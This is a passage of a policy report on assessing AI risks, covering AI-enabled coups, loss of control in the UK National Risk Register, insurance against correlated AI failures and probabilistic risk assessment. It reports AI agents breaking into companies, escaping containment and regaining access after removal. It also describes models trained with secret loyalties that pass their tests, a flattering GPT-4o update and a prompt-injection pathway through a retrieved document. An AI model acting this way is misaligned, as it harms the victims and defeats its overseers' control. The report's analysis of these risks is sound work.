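A small group could also use AI to take power deliberately. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* that people who want to overthrow a government have until now needed many others to help, or at least not to resist. Soldiers may refuse to fire, and officials may leak the plan. AI that could replace these soldiers and officials would remove this obstacle, even in an established democracy.

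They describe several ways it could happen. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Someone inside an AI company could train a secret loyalty into a model. The model would pass its tests, spread through the armed forces and act on that loyalty only when the moment came. Or a few people could keep exclusive access to an AI that was superhuman at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, and use it to gain an advantage before anyone else had a similar system.

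These plans require AI that reliably obeys the people who control it, whereas the takeover that Christiano fears requires AI that doesn't. The same system can't easily pose both risks, so better control of AI lowers the risk of that takeover but may raise the risk from these plans. An assessor who is unsure how controllable advanced AI will be should weight the risk from these plans by the probability that AI will reliably obey, and the risk of takeover by the probability that it won't.

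Armies are also cautious about new equipment, so they would probably introduce autonomous weapons over many years, and rival officers, courts and allied governments would have time to object. Several companies build leading models, which makes it harder for one group to gain a monopoly. These are good reasons to think a coup is unlikely soon. They are less convincing if AI progress becomes very fast, because a lead of a few months could then be decisive. They are also less convincing if a war persuades governments to put AI in command before testing it properly.

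AI systems might themselves refuse, as some of OpenAI's agents did during the attack on Hugging Face. But copies of a single model would tend to share any weakness in their restraint, so an army of a hundred thousand copies might in effect have only one conscience, unlike a human army of that size, whose members each have their own.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers check their models for secret loyalties, forbid them to help with coups, and share the most capable systems with several independent groups. They want governments to buy AI for critical purposes from more than one supplier and to set rules for how officials may use it. Sharing these systems conflicts with precautions against other risks. Anthropic and OpenAI restricted their best hacking models to protect banks and other targets, but such restrictions leave an important ability in fewer hands. Giving courts, legislative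 auditors and opposition parties access under tight security would reduce that concentration without releasing the models to everyone.

### Acting before the figures change

Unemployment is the easiest of these harms to observe. The Current Population Survey appears monthly, and the payroll series can show a change in hiring almost as soon as it happens. More detailed surveys are slower; the Census survey data that Brynjolfsson and colleagues used in August 2026 ran only to 2024. Governments can also respond fairly quickly once unemployment rises, by extending benefits or cutting taxes on employment. For the next two years, an assessor could leave the baseline estimate of mass unemployment roughly unchanged, raise the estimate for entry-level office work, and add a scenario in which AI quickly takes over most of that work.

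Governments should prepare for a loss of tax revenue before labour's share of national income falls. Legislators take years to change how they tax capital, and agreements on taxing foreign companies take longer. A government that waited would have to negotiate those changes while its revenue was already shrinking. If human-level AI has at least a 10% chance of existing by the end of 2030, finance ministries should work out their options now, though they need not raise any tax yet.

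Citizens' loss of political influence calls for the earliest action, although the evidence for it is the weakest. Employment data would not reveal that a military AI system was secretly loyal to someone, and once a government can rule without its citizens' cooperation, they may have no peaceful way to reverse this. Several precautions would cause little disruption while armies and ministries still employ mostly people. Legislatures could require human officers to authorise any domestic use of force, demand independent tests of AI before the armed forces adopt it, and keep enough trained staff who could run essential services without AI and refuse orders.

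## The UK National Risk Register and AI

Emergency planners usually start from a list of risks, so a harm that isn't on it may get no preparation. The UK government's public list is the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on 14 July. It covers several kinds of cyber attack that AI could make easier, but it appears to have no entry for loss of control of AI, which ministers say is on a separate list.

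### How a risk gets into the register

The register is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment and omits some sensitive risks. The lead department for each risk estimates its likelihood and impact. Independently chaired panels of scientific and technical experts then review the estimates, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026).

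Every entry describes a reasonable worst-case scenario. For river flooding, the 2026 scenario is a two-week flood in a large urban area that cuts off electricity and telecoms for several weeks. With that much detail, a council can work out how many generators and temporary homes it would need. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments* defines likelihood as the chance that the scenario happens at least once in the assessment period. The impact score depends on the most severe effects across seven areas, including human welfare, essential services, the economy and security.

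The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, written for the 2023 edition of the register, describes the register's scenarios as a representative set for planning, not a full list, because many risks have the same consequences. For example, a hospital needs a generator whether a storm or sabotage has cut the power. Officials can therefore argue that existing plans already cover much of the harm an uncontrolled AI system would do.

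### AI as a chronic risk

The UK government divides risks into acute and chronic. An acute risk is a distinct event that needs an emergency response, such as a fire or a terrorist attack. A chronic risk, such as climate change, does damage gradually over many years. The 2025 register mentioned AI only as a chronic risk, and the government covered it in a separate document that July, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*. Its entry on the "use and capability" of AI is one of 26. Others cover cyber threats, reliance on digital platforms and the dominance of global technology companies.

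Officials thought the usual probability estimates worked less well for long-lasting problems that affect many parts of society, so they reviewed the evidence, held workshops about possible futures and mapped how the risks might affect one another. This method suits the slow loss of political influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which has no starting date and isn't something emergency services could respond to. But it doesn't give AI a score that can be compared with the score for a flood or a pandemic.

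The analysis also suggests that organisations combine several chronic risks into a scenario and follow it over 20 years. In its example, AI-designed ransomware makes cyber attacks more frequent and more serious, and firms can't hire enough specialists to defend themselves. People still carry out the attacks, and AI only makes them better at it.

### The new entries of July 2026

In the 2026 edition, AI also affected the acute risks. The government added seven of them, including cyber attacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* connects these additions with the rapid spread of more sophisticated AI. Another new entry, "digital resilience failure", draws on the CrowdStrike outage of 2024. (The announcement and the official guide name eight new risks between them, so they must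 count some changes differently.)

All three cyber attacks have a likelihood of 5–25% over two years and a "moderate" impact, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. For the attack on data centres, that means up to 200 deaths and costs of hundreds of millions of pounds. In the water scenario, an intruder uses destructive software to stop a company from monitoring or controlling its equipment, and recovery takes several months.

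None of the new entries is a loss-of-control scenario, and the guide to the register never mentions loss of control. Since the previous edition treated AI only as a chronic risk, the 2026 edition almost certainly has no separate entry for loss of control. The classified assessment might have one.

An MP asked in February whether the next edition would include such scenarios. The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026) replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that they were in an AI risk register held by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. He added that the government keeps all entries in the national register under review.

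A department can sensibly keep its own list of risks. The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) complements the national register by covering health risks in more detail, and pandemics also have an entry in the register itself, which every local planner can read. Jarvis did not mention any equivalent for loss of control.

### Who plans, who exercises and who pays

| | Acute risk | Chronic risk |
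|---|---|---|
| Examples | Pandemic, flood, cyber attack | Climate change, antimicrobial resistance, AI |
| Assessment | A worst-case scenario with likelihood and impact scores | A review of the evidence and of possible futures |
| Planning | A lead department must make sure that plans for response and recovery exist | Policymakers get examples of measures, which may not be government policy |
| Exercises | National and local emergency exercises | Workshops that organisations can run themselves |
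| Next update | At "appropriate intervals", most recently after about a year | Before the end of this Parliament, which could mean 2029 |

Listing a risk as acute also affects planning outside central government. England has 38 Local Resilience Forums, in which emergency services, councils and health providers plan together. Each forum adapts the national risks to its own area. Cumbria's forum, for example, is concerned about fuel deliveries to remote villages, and Surrey's about Heathrow and Gatwick airports.

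The largest exercises concern acute risks. The government recently ran its biggest-ever pandemic exercise. In 2027, according to Defence Online, ministers and hundreds of officials will rehearse their response to hybrid attacks in the largest home defence exercise for decades. Such attacks can combine hacking, sabotage and disinformation.

A department that must ensure plans exist has a better case for funding than one that only has to consider the problem, though inclusion in the register doesn't itself bring a budget. Defence Online reports about £1 billion for health protection under a new pandemic strategy and £1.83 billion for a network of biosecurity centres.

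An MP also asked in February how the government coordinates its preparations for loss of control. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied in March by describing the AI Security Institute's research and a consortium that would provide up to £27 million for research on making AI behave as intended. That sum is not strictly comparable with funding for biosecurity centres, because they also deal with outbreaks that happen every year. But Narayan named no response plan, exercise or lead department, and research on preventing an emergency does not prepare the government to respond to one.

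The government tries to connect its two lists. Whenever it updates the register, departments must show how chronic risks, including AI, could affect the acute risks they own. For example, the department responsible for water has to consider how AI could help someone attack a water company. This works well for misuse, because the attack already has an entry and an owner. If an AI agent broke into the company's systems without anyone telling it to and cut off the water supply, the same department would have to deal with the shortage, but it is unclear who would be responsible for stopping the agent.

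### The Australian estimate on the UK scale

Australian researchers have tried to score loss of control using the UK's method, and describe the results in *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), an article in The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site. Sixty-four experts in AI and governance estimated the chance that each of five AI threats would do serious harm in the next five years. The estimate for loss of control was 10–20%.

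The definition covers events in which an AI company loses control of a model because the model copies itself, repeatedly improves itself or gets around containment measures. Such an event counts towards the estimate only if it causes more than nine deaths or costs more than $20 million. The attack on Hugging Face fits the definition because OpenAI's agents escaped containment, but it would count only if it passed one of those thresholds.

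Taken at face value, the 10–20% estimate falls in the UK's 5–25% band, as does the "disease X" pandemic. UK government guidance calls this band "High", while Infosecurity Magazine calls it "highly unlikely", so it is better to use the numbers. The Australian researchers concluded that loss of control is comparable to a pandemic in likelihood and consequence.

The two likelihoods measure different things, however. The UK figure is the chance of one scenario, in which up to half the population falls ill. The Australian figure is the chance of any event above a low threshold, so an AI break-in that cost $25 million would count. If a tenth of the Australian 10–20% came from events as bad as the pandemic scenario, the chance of an event that severe would be 1–2%, one band lower.

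The assessment period can also change the band. The register allows two years for malicious risks and five for accidents, and an AI agent that attacks a company on its own initiative is not clearly either. If the risk is the same every year, the conversion from five years to two is

two-year risk = 1 − (1 − five-year risk)^(2/5)

which turns 10% into 4.1% and 20% into 8.5%.

| What the register would count | Assessment period | Likelihood | UK band |
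|---|---|---|---|
| Any event above the Australian threshold | Five years | 10–20% | 5–25% |
| Any event above the Australian threshold | Two years | 4.1–8.5% | 1–5% or 5–25% |
| Only events as bad as the pandemic scenario | Five years | 1–2% | 1–5% |
| Only events as bad as the pandemic scenario | Two years | 0.4–0.8% | 0.2–1% |

One survey answer can therefore justify three different bands, even if everyone accepts the experts' judgement. That judgement is also open to question, because the experts had no past cases to check it against. They also answered before the incidents of 2026, which are a reason to raise the estimate for small events much more than for catastrophic ones. The 1–5% band is a reasonable starting point for a worst-case loss-of-control scenario. A score of 5–25% should go only to a much milder scenario with a lower impact score.

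### Whether responders could plan for it

A risk register is for people who have to act on it. Hospital managers can't rehearse a response to "AI escapes human control" unless they know which computers are affected, what has stopped working and who can switch the system off. An entry without those details might frighten people without helping them prepare, which is a fair reason to keep vague risks out of the register. Even without an entry, plans for power cuts and computer failures would help with many of the effects.

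General plans would not be enough, however. Unlike a storm, an AI agent that still had access to a network could shut it down again after engineers had restored it. The agent might also read staff emails about how to remove it. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (October 2026) accepts that a major incident involving AI agents could move faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments are used to, and that responding to one would require new expertise.

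The lack of a historical record is a weaker reason for leaving out loss of control. An older method paper for the classified assessment, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published, requires departments to base each scenario on suitable evidence, such as intelligence reports, accurate data or historical precedent. This rule excludes far-fetched scenarios, but it can also make planners focus too much on the last disaster. Before Covid-19, officials had based their worst-case pandemic on influenza. They now plan for all five routes by which diseases spread, and the register includes a score for a pandemic caused by an unidentified pathogen. They can therefore also plan for an AI failure that has not happened yet.

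Planners also have more evidence now than they did for the 2026 edition, which the government published five days before a security alert led OpenAI to discover its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The method paper accepts intelligence reports and precedents as evidence, and there are now detailed accounts of several break-ins by AI agents. None of these break-ins was a national emergency, so planners would still have to imagine how one could become much worse.

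Short assessment periods also cause problems when a risk is growing. Suppose the chance of a serious incident is 0.5% this year and doubles every year. The chance of at least one incident over two years is 1.5%, which falls in the 1–5% band. Over five years it is 14.7%, which falls in the next band up. The government could catch the increase by updating the register often, but preparations can take longer than two years. If it takes four years to train specialists and build isolated backup systems, a department that waits for the two-year score to rise will start too late. The assessment period for a growing risk should be at least as long as the preparations take.

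### What changed after the summer

In September the AI minister told Parliament about the summer's incidents. Narayan (2026) noted in *Artificial intelligence update* that AI agents had taken "consequential actions beyond what their operators intended", including in the AI Security Institute's own tests. In October the government announced that the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre were working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. It also said it would explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before Parliament, to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI risks, including loss of control.

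So within three months of the register's publication, the government was treating loss of control partly as an emergency to prepare for. This revision is sound because it responds to real incidents and doesn't depend on forecasts of superhuman AI. But it came more slowly than the bank supervisors' response to Mythos, and the government had still only promised most of the changes. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, pointed out that the plans had no timetable and put no obligation on AI developers, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI threats*.

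Polo also warned that any duty to report incidents might apply only to the victims. That would be a serious gap, because neither of the first two organisations Anthropic contacted about its models' break-ins had noticed anything, so neither could have reported a break-in. Developers are the obvious choice to report incidents because they hold the records of what their agents did.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham has since told a parliamentary committee that the world is approaching a "dangerous tipping point" as AI moves towards building its successors. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that he wants countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI systems. An international agreement might prevent some emergencies, but British hospitals would still need to know what to do if the agreement failed.

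### A possible entry for the next edition

The government can treat AI as both a chronic and an acute risk. Climate change is on the chronic list, while the floods and heatwaves it worsens have their own acute entries. The government could likewise keep its long-term analysis of AI and add one sudden event caused by AI to the register.

One possible scenario starts with a software company that uses AI agents to maintain systems for hospitals and water companies. The agents spread to machines they were never meant to use and regain access each time staff remove them. Hospitals have to choose between leaving the affected systems running and disconnecting them, which would also cut off patient records. In an exercise based on this scenario, officials would soon need to know who can legally order a cloud provider to shut down its machines, how long a hospital can work on paper and how staff would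 communicate if they could no longer trust their own network.

The department responsible for AI could own the entry, with the health and water authorities planning for their own services. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has recommended that the register list who is responsible for each risk, how well existing safeguards work and how quickly the risk develops. Recording the speed would be especially useful here, since a plan that takes two days to bring ministers together is little help if the agents spread in an hour. Officials could also add an AI agent to the home defence exercise in 2027, without waiting for the register's next edition.

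### A 30-year assessment in the United States

American law covers a much longer period. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires the Department of Homeland Security and FEMA to assess risks over the next 30 years that could set back human civilisation or cause extinction, explicitly including threats from emerging technologies. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, written for the government in 2024, covers AI, nuclear war, severe pandemics, rapid climate change, supervolcanoes, and asteroid and comet impacts.

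The longer period makes rare events much harder to dismiss. A catastrophe with a 0.2% chance each year has a 0.4% chance over two years and about 1% over five, but nearly 6% over 30. The American approach also starts from the size of the harm, so AI qualified even though it had not yet caused an emergency.

But RAND's assessment is far less useful to a local emergency manager than a British scenario about a flooded city. The Act also requires an update only every ten years. RAND finished its assessment before AI agents broke into companies in the 2026 incidents, and the next assessment may not appear until 2034. AI abilities that double every few months could make such an assessment obsolete well before then. Britain, by contrast, updates its register often but assesses risks over only a short period. It could keep its current scores for responders and add 30-year estimates for the few risks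 that could become catastrophic, revising them in every new edition.

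## Insurers and losses that strike everyone at once

In 2025 and 2026, dozens of American insurers asked regulators for permission to stop covering AI risks. These decisions are worth examining because an insurer that underestimates a risk has to pay the claims, whereas a government can put a risk on a register without having to pay for it.

### Why insurers need independent losses

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. On average it pays ten claims, or $10 million. If the claims are independent, the number varies from year to year with a standard deviation of

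√(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 3.1 claims

The total therefore usually falls within about $3 million of the average, and an insurer with $20 million available could pay every claim in more than 99.8% of years. Selling more policies makes the total more predictable: with 100,000, the standard deviation falls from 31% of the average to 3%.

If one shared cause makes all 1,000 customers claim together or not at all, claims still average $10 million a year, but each year there is a 1% chance of a $1 billion loss. To be sure of paying, the insurer needs $1 billion in reserve. If investors want an extra 8% a year for putting that money at risk, premiums must bring in $80 million on top of the $10 million for claims. Selling more policies exposed to the same cause would make the possible loss larger.

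Most real portfolios lie between these extremes, but even if the shared cause accounts for only a tenth of each customer's risk, the insurer faces a 0.1% yearly chance of losing $1 billion.

### Thousands of customers and a few models

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three developers supply the models behind more than 80% of business AI systems. If the 1,000 customers in the example were divided equally among three models, a serious flaw in one model would still lead to about $333 million in claims at once. An insurer can limit its hurricane losses by covering houses in many regions, but Bolivar reports in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* that a flaw in a popular model could cause losses across industries and countries.

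A model can cause many losses at once without breaking down. In 2025 OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later because the model had begun to flatter users and reinforce their delusions. A court ruling could also make thousands of companies liable for something their AI systems had done all along. Trout and colleagues note that unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring American liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s.

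Some features of the market reduce the danger: each developer offers several models that fail in different ways, most companies that build AI products keep a backup from another developer, and developers repair flaws quickly. A backup helps in an outage, but it does little for a company whose AI has already given thousands of clients the same wrong advice. No flaw in a shared model has yet caused a major insured loss, so nobody knows how much of the risk is shared.

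### Exclusions

Most business insurance policies neither mention AI nor exclude it, which insurers call "silent" cover. If a company's chatbot promises customers a warranty that the company never offered, for example, the company's cyber policy may not pay because nobody broke into its systems, and its liability policy may not pay either. The insurance broker Lockton (2026), in a report with the AI insurer Armilla, uses a similar case to show that insurers may not cover what they intended to.

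Trout and colleagues report that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in silent cover, which means insurers haven't charged for it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company led their report and sells specialist AI insurance. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*, some people in the industry call such warnings overblown and part of a sales campaign.

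Insurers have begun to remove this cover. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. More than 60 insurance groups have applied to use AI exclusions, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. By April, state regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover for a claim merely because someone alleged that AI was used.

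The filings overstate the retreat in one respect, because an insurer with permission to exclude AI may still cover it. AIG, for example, says it has no current plans to use its exclusion. But the law firm Fenwick points out that insurers can also reduce cover less visibly, by changing definitions or the questions on application forms.

CSIS cites a finding by the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, that generative AI violates three of the nine usual conditions for insurability. Insurers can't put a limit on the worst loss, they don't know what a typical claim will cost, and they can't see how customers use AI. To show how widely costs can range, CSIS compares the 812 Canadian dollars that Air Canada had to pay after its chatbot invented a refund policy with Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. But the settlement concerned the books Anthropic had used for training,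 not a mistake by its model. An insurer could price these two kinds of claim separately, and so would face less uncertainty than the comparison suggests.

### What underwriters expected

In mid-2025 the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers at Lloyd's of London, asked its members about possible losses from AI. It used their answers to rate how plausible each scenario was and how large the loss would be relative to the policy's limit, then multiplied the two ratings.

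| Scenario | Plausibility (out of 5) | Size of loss (out of 5) | Overall score (out of 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI gives a professional firm's clients wrong advice | 2.82 | 3.80 | 10.72 |
| An AI malfunction shuts down a company's computer systems | 3.42 | 2.87 | 9.82 |
| A self-driving car injures a passenger | 2.60 | 3.15 | 8.19 |
| A company recalls harmful products that AI designed or made | 1.45 | 3.15 | 4.57 |

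The association describes the top two scores as "moderate" and the others as "low" and "minimal". But each score is for a single loss. The survey did not measure how many customers might suffer the same loss on the same day, so the total could be very large even if the scores are low.

The scores are also based on opinions, because the association had little claims data. It received 144 responses in all, but only six to 19 for each of these scenarios. Respondents mostly considered their customers' precautions adequate, although the association acknowledges that insurers often don't know whether a customer uses AI.

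### Specialist cover and its limits

A few insurers now sell policies written for AI. Since 2018, Munich Re has offered one that pays if a system's accuracy falls below an agreed level. Armilla covers up to $25 million per customer and AIUC up to $50 million. AIUC also requires its customers to meet a safety standard, and outside assessors check their compliance every quarter. These limits are low for the largest companies. OpenAI has reportedly obtained up to $300 million of cover, but it faces claims for billions.

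*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 threats from AI with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Several products are marketed as covering copyright claims or false statements by AI. None publicly offers cover for the combined losses when one developer's failure affects many insured companies.

A limit on each policy does not protect an insurer when many customers suffer losses at once. If 1,000 customers each have $25 million of cover and one flaw affects them all, the insurer could owe $25 billion. Some insurers therefore exclude losses that begin with a failure of the developer's model. To apply such an exclusion, they must show that the model was at fault rather than the software the customer built around it. Trout and colleagues suggest giving the same prompts to the model on its own to see whether it repeats the error. This test requires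 detailed records, and a customer that kept none could face a long dispute.

### Cyber cover after Mythos

Claude Mythos Preview first affected the wording of cyber insurance policies rather than their price. Three weeks after Anthropic announced the model, *Cyber insurers reassess AI exposure as Mythos shifts focus to policy coverage* (Garlick, 2026) reported that insurers were discussing whether to keep covering AI-assisted attacks automatically. One broker thought Lloyd's might require every insurer in its market to exclude them, as it had done with some losses from war. Others were less worried, noting that defenders also use AI and expecting it to produce more competent hackers rather than much more sophisticated attacks.

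More competent hackers would still make insurers' prices inaccurate. Suppose an attack on a small firm costs a criminal gang $50,000 in labour and has a one-in-ten chance of earning a $200,000 ransom. The expected income is $20,000, so the gang leaves the firm alone. If AI cuts the cost to $5,000, the attack becomes worthwhile. Insurers could not predict this from past claims, which date from a time when such firms were not worth attacking.

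Insurers can charge more if separate attacks become more frequent. Higher prices are not enough if attackers use one flaw against thousands of customers in the same week, because insurers would need far more capital to cover the claims. Excluding AI-assisted attacks would work poorly in either case. Victims often can't tell whether an attacker used AI, and if most attackers come to use it, the policy will cover very little.

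In July, Verisk confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents, 11 days before OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Existing policies may already fail to cover such incidents. For example, a policy that covers the actions of a "user" and defines a user as an employee or contractor may not cover an agent's actions.

### The precedent of silent cyber cover

Insurers had a similar problem with computer attacks. After the NotPetya malware spread around the world in 2017, the drug company Merck claimed for its losses under policies that did not clearly deal with such an attack. Its insurers argued that an exclusion for acts of war applied. The dispute over about $1.4 billion did not end until January 2024.

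In July 2019 Lloyd's ordered the insurers in its market to state in every policy whether it covered losses from cyber events. The rule applied first to property damage and later to liability and reinsurance, according to Regulation Tomorrow. CSIS wants American regulators to set a similar deadline for AI losses. Some companies would lose cover they thought they had, but they would find out before a disaster and could look for a specialist policy.

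Cyber insurance took about 20 years to become a major product. CSIS also cites the legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff, who found that insurers competed on price and did little to make their customers more secure. Clear policy wording settles who pays for a loss, but insurers still have to estimate how much they could lose if many customers were hit at once.

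### What the retreat says about AI

Insurers' behaviour is good evidence that they cannot price the AI systems companies use now, but it is weak evidence about human-level AI, because most policies last about a year and an insurer can change the terms at renewal. An insurer that expects human-level AI in 2030 has much the same reasons to sell or refuse a policy for 2026 as one that expects it in 2050.

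Insurers also have little reason to distinguish between disasters that would bankrupt them. If an insurer has $10 billion, a $50 billion loss and the collapse of civilisation both cost its shareholders $10 billion. Trout and colleagues accept that no institution can insure against human extinction. A low premium therefore wouldn't mean that insurers consider extinction unlikely.

Even for ordinary losses, an insurer may refuse cover because it is uncertain about the risk rather than because it thinks the risk is high. An insurer that would sell cover if it knew the yearly chance of a claim was 2% may refuse if it thinks the chance could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argue that worries about insuring AI will prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted", because existing policies already pay some claims and a specialist market is developing.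 They could be right about everyday errors even if losses from a shared model remain uninsurable.

Given this uncertainty, it makes sense for insurers to limit their exposure to shared failures, but not to exclude every claim that mentions AI. They would do better to record which models each customer depends on and add up the possible claims for each model. Trout and colleagues also recommend detailed disaster scenarios with estimates of the losses to expect once in 100 or 250 years. Governments could use these figures to judge how severe a shared failure would be, even if its likelihood is unknown.

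### A public backstop

A sudden withdrawal of insurance can make a disaster worse. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers began to exclude terrorism. Many loans required borrowers to have that cover, so airlines grounded planes and developers halted major building projects. Trout and colleagues put the cost of the attacks at about $150 billion in today's money, including $56 billion for lost lives and property. They attribute part of the rest to the loss of insurance, though public fear did more damage. In 2002 the US government agreed to share future losses from terrorism.

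Nuclear power offers another model. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because no insurer would provide unlimited cover for a nuclear accident, according to Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the law*. Ordinary insurers now pay roughly the first $500 million of damage, the nuclear industry collectively pays about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. If an accident cost $50 billion, the government would pay about $36.5 billion.

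CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a similar scheme for AI, but first set up a national database of AI incidents to provide some data on losses. (Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed inspectors for AI, funded the report, which also recommends licensing them.) *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes a comparable division, with private insurance for ordinary harm by AI agents and a public or pooled fund for failures that affect all of a developer's customers.

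The nuclear model would need substantial changes to cover AI. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors, all at known sites under one regulator, so everyone can tell when one has had an accident. A flawed AI model might cause small losses at thousands of companies in different industries. Congress would have to specify in advance which losses count as one event and who decides, or the courts could spend years on those questions.

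A more basic objection is that companies take less care when someone else will pay. Suppose an AI developer could spend $200 million a year to halve a 1% yearly chance of causing $100 billion of damage. This would prevent an average of $500 million of damage a year, more than it costs. But if the government pays for all damage above $10 billion, the developer saves only $50 million a year on average and has no financial reason to take the precaution.

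Even without a backstop, bankruptcy has the same effect, because a developer worth $10 billion can't pay more than that, however much it legally owes. A public guarantee therefore weakens the incentives of rich developers most, since they could have paid for much more of the damage themselves. Trout and colleagues add that governments would probably rescue the economy after a major AI disaster anyway. In their view, an agreement made beforehand at least lets the government demand premiums and safety measures in return.

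A government backstop could make companies less careful as soon as it exists, even if it never pays out. CSIS overlooks this when it suggests that a backstop that never had to pay would cost nothing. Trout and colleagues cite evidence of the problem in the American terrorism insurance scheme, which they describe as a subsidy. They prefer the nuclear approach, in which every operator pays towards a large accident at any plant and so has a reason to watch the others. This would work less well for AI, because only a few developers would share the cost and one flaw might affect several of them at once. The government would need to charge each developer according to its risk and make independent testing a condition of cover. It would have much less power to insist on either after a disaster, when companies and their customers urgently needed the money.

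## Methods for estimating risks that have no record

An insurer can refuse to cover a risk it can't price, but a government or hospital faces the risk anyway and has to decide how much to spend on it without any past losses to count. American regulators had this problem in the 1970s, when they wanted to estimate the chance of a catastrophic accident at nuclear power plants that had never had one. They used probabilistic risk assessment, which is now the model for a detailed proposal for estimating risks from AI.

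### From reactors to AI

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 broke a catastrophe into small failures that engineers could study one at a time. A *fault tree* starts from the accident, such as damage to the reactor core, and works back to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. An *event tree* starts from one failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches on whether each safety system works or fails. Engineers had no record of such accidents, but they knew how often pumps and valves failed and could combine those rates into a probability for the accident.

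In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) apply the method to general-purpose AI. Nobody can divide an AI model into parts with known failure rates, and a model may fail in ways its developers did not foresee. Given these limits, Wisakanto and colleagues prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one, and they accept rough estimates in order to cover many more kinds of harm.

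### From a list of hazards to a risk level

Assessors begin by listing hazards under four headings: what the AI can do, what it knows about dangerous subjects, what it has access to, and which parts of society it could harm. They take one item at a time and imagine it at the highest level the system could plausibly reach, with everything else unchanged. For example, they might ask whether a model with its present knowledge of chemistry would become dangerous if connected to a robot laboratory. They consider both harm from an AI that succeeds at something nobody should want and harm from one that fails at something useful. The two can combine, as when an agent that plans very well misunderstands a safety rule and competently carries out a dangerous plan.

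For each serious hazard, assessors *trace a pathway* from the AI to the harm. In one such pathway, an attacker plants a document among the files that a company's AI assistant consults. The assistant retrieves the document, follows instructions hidden in it and sends private data to the attacker. Assessors also work backwards from the leak, which may reveal other routes to the same harm. Then they consider how the damage could spread. If many hospitals adopt similar models, for instance, the same group of patients could get worse diagnoses at all of them.

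The next task is to *assign probabilities*. Each step gets a conditional probability, which is the chance that it happens if the earlier steps have happened. For deliberate misuse, a simple version is

chance of harm = chance the ability exists × chance someone misuses it, if it exists × chance the misuse does harm

Assessors can use results from other tests. If testers got past a safety filter in 30% of their attempts, that is partial evidence of how often an attacker would. Because data are scarce, assessors choose from nine broad bands of likelihood, the lowest of which covers probabilities below one in a trillion. They rate severity on a six-level scale, from marginal to globally catastrophic. A standard table converts the two ratings into a risk level from 0 to 9.

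Throughout, assessors *record the uncertainty* by writing down their assumptions, the quality of the evidence, their possible biases and how much the answer would change if an important assumption were wrong. Team members make separate estimates, compare their reasons where the estimates differ widely, and keep the highest estimate that still seems reasonable. This makes them less likely to overlook a danger, but it also pushes the results upwards. A ministry should therefore correct for the difference before ranking such a figure against a best estimate for floods.

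The headline result can also err in the opposite direction and understate the total risk, because it gives only the highest risk level found. Fifty independent pathways with a 1% chance each would together have a 39% chance of at least one disaster, but the headline could be the same for a single 1% pathway. A separate table counts the scenarios at each level, so a careful reader could notice the difference.

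When Wisakanto and colleagues published the method, users had only begun to test the spreadsheet that guides assessors through it, and full case studies were still to come. A thorough assessment also requires a lot of time, specialists from several fields, and access to information that AI companies often keep private.

### How small disagreements multiply

Two assessors might estimate the chance of a long blackout over the next five years as follows. The figures are invented.

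| Step, if the earlier ones have happened | Assessor A | Assessor B |
|---|---|---|
| A model exists that can take over a power grid's control systems | 50% | 100% |
| Someone uses it to attack the country's grid | 10% | 20% |
| The attack gets past the grid operator's security | 20% | 40% |
| Engineers can't restore power within a week | 10% | 20% |
| **Whole pathway** | **0.1%** | **1.6%** |

Assessor A multiplies 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 and gets 0.1%. Assessor B doubles each figure, a modest disagreement for events nobody has seen, and gets 1.6%, which is 16 times as high. A would put the blackout in the lowest band of the UK register's scale, and B would put it two bands higher.

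The gap would usually be smaller if people's errors were unrelated, because guesses that were too high would partly offset guesses that were too low. If each of four guesses is typically wrong by a factor of two, and the errors are unrelated, the product is typically wrong by a factor of about four. But a person's view of AI will probably push every guess in the same direction, down if they think AI is overrated and up if they fear it.

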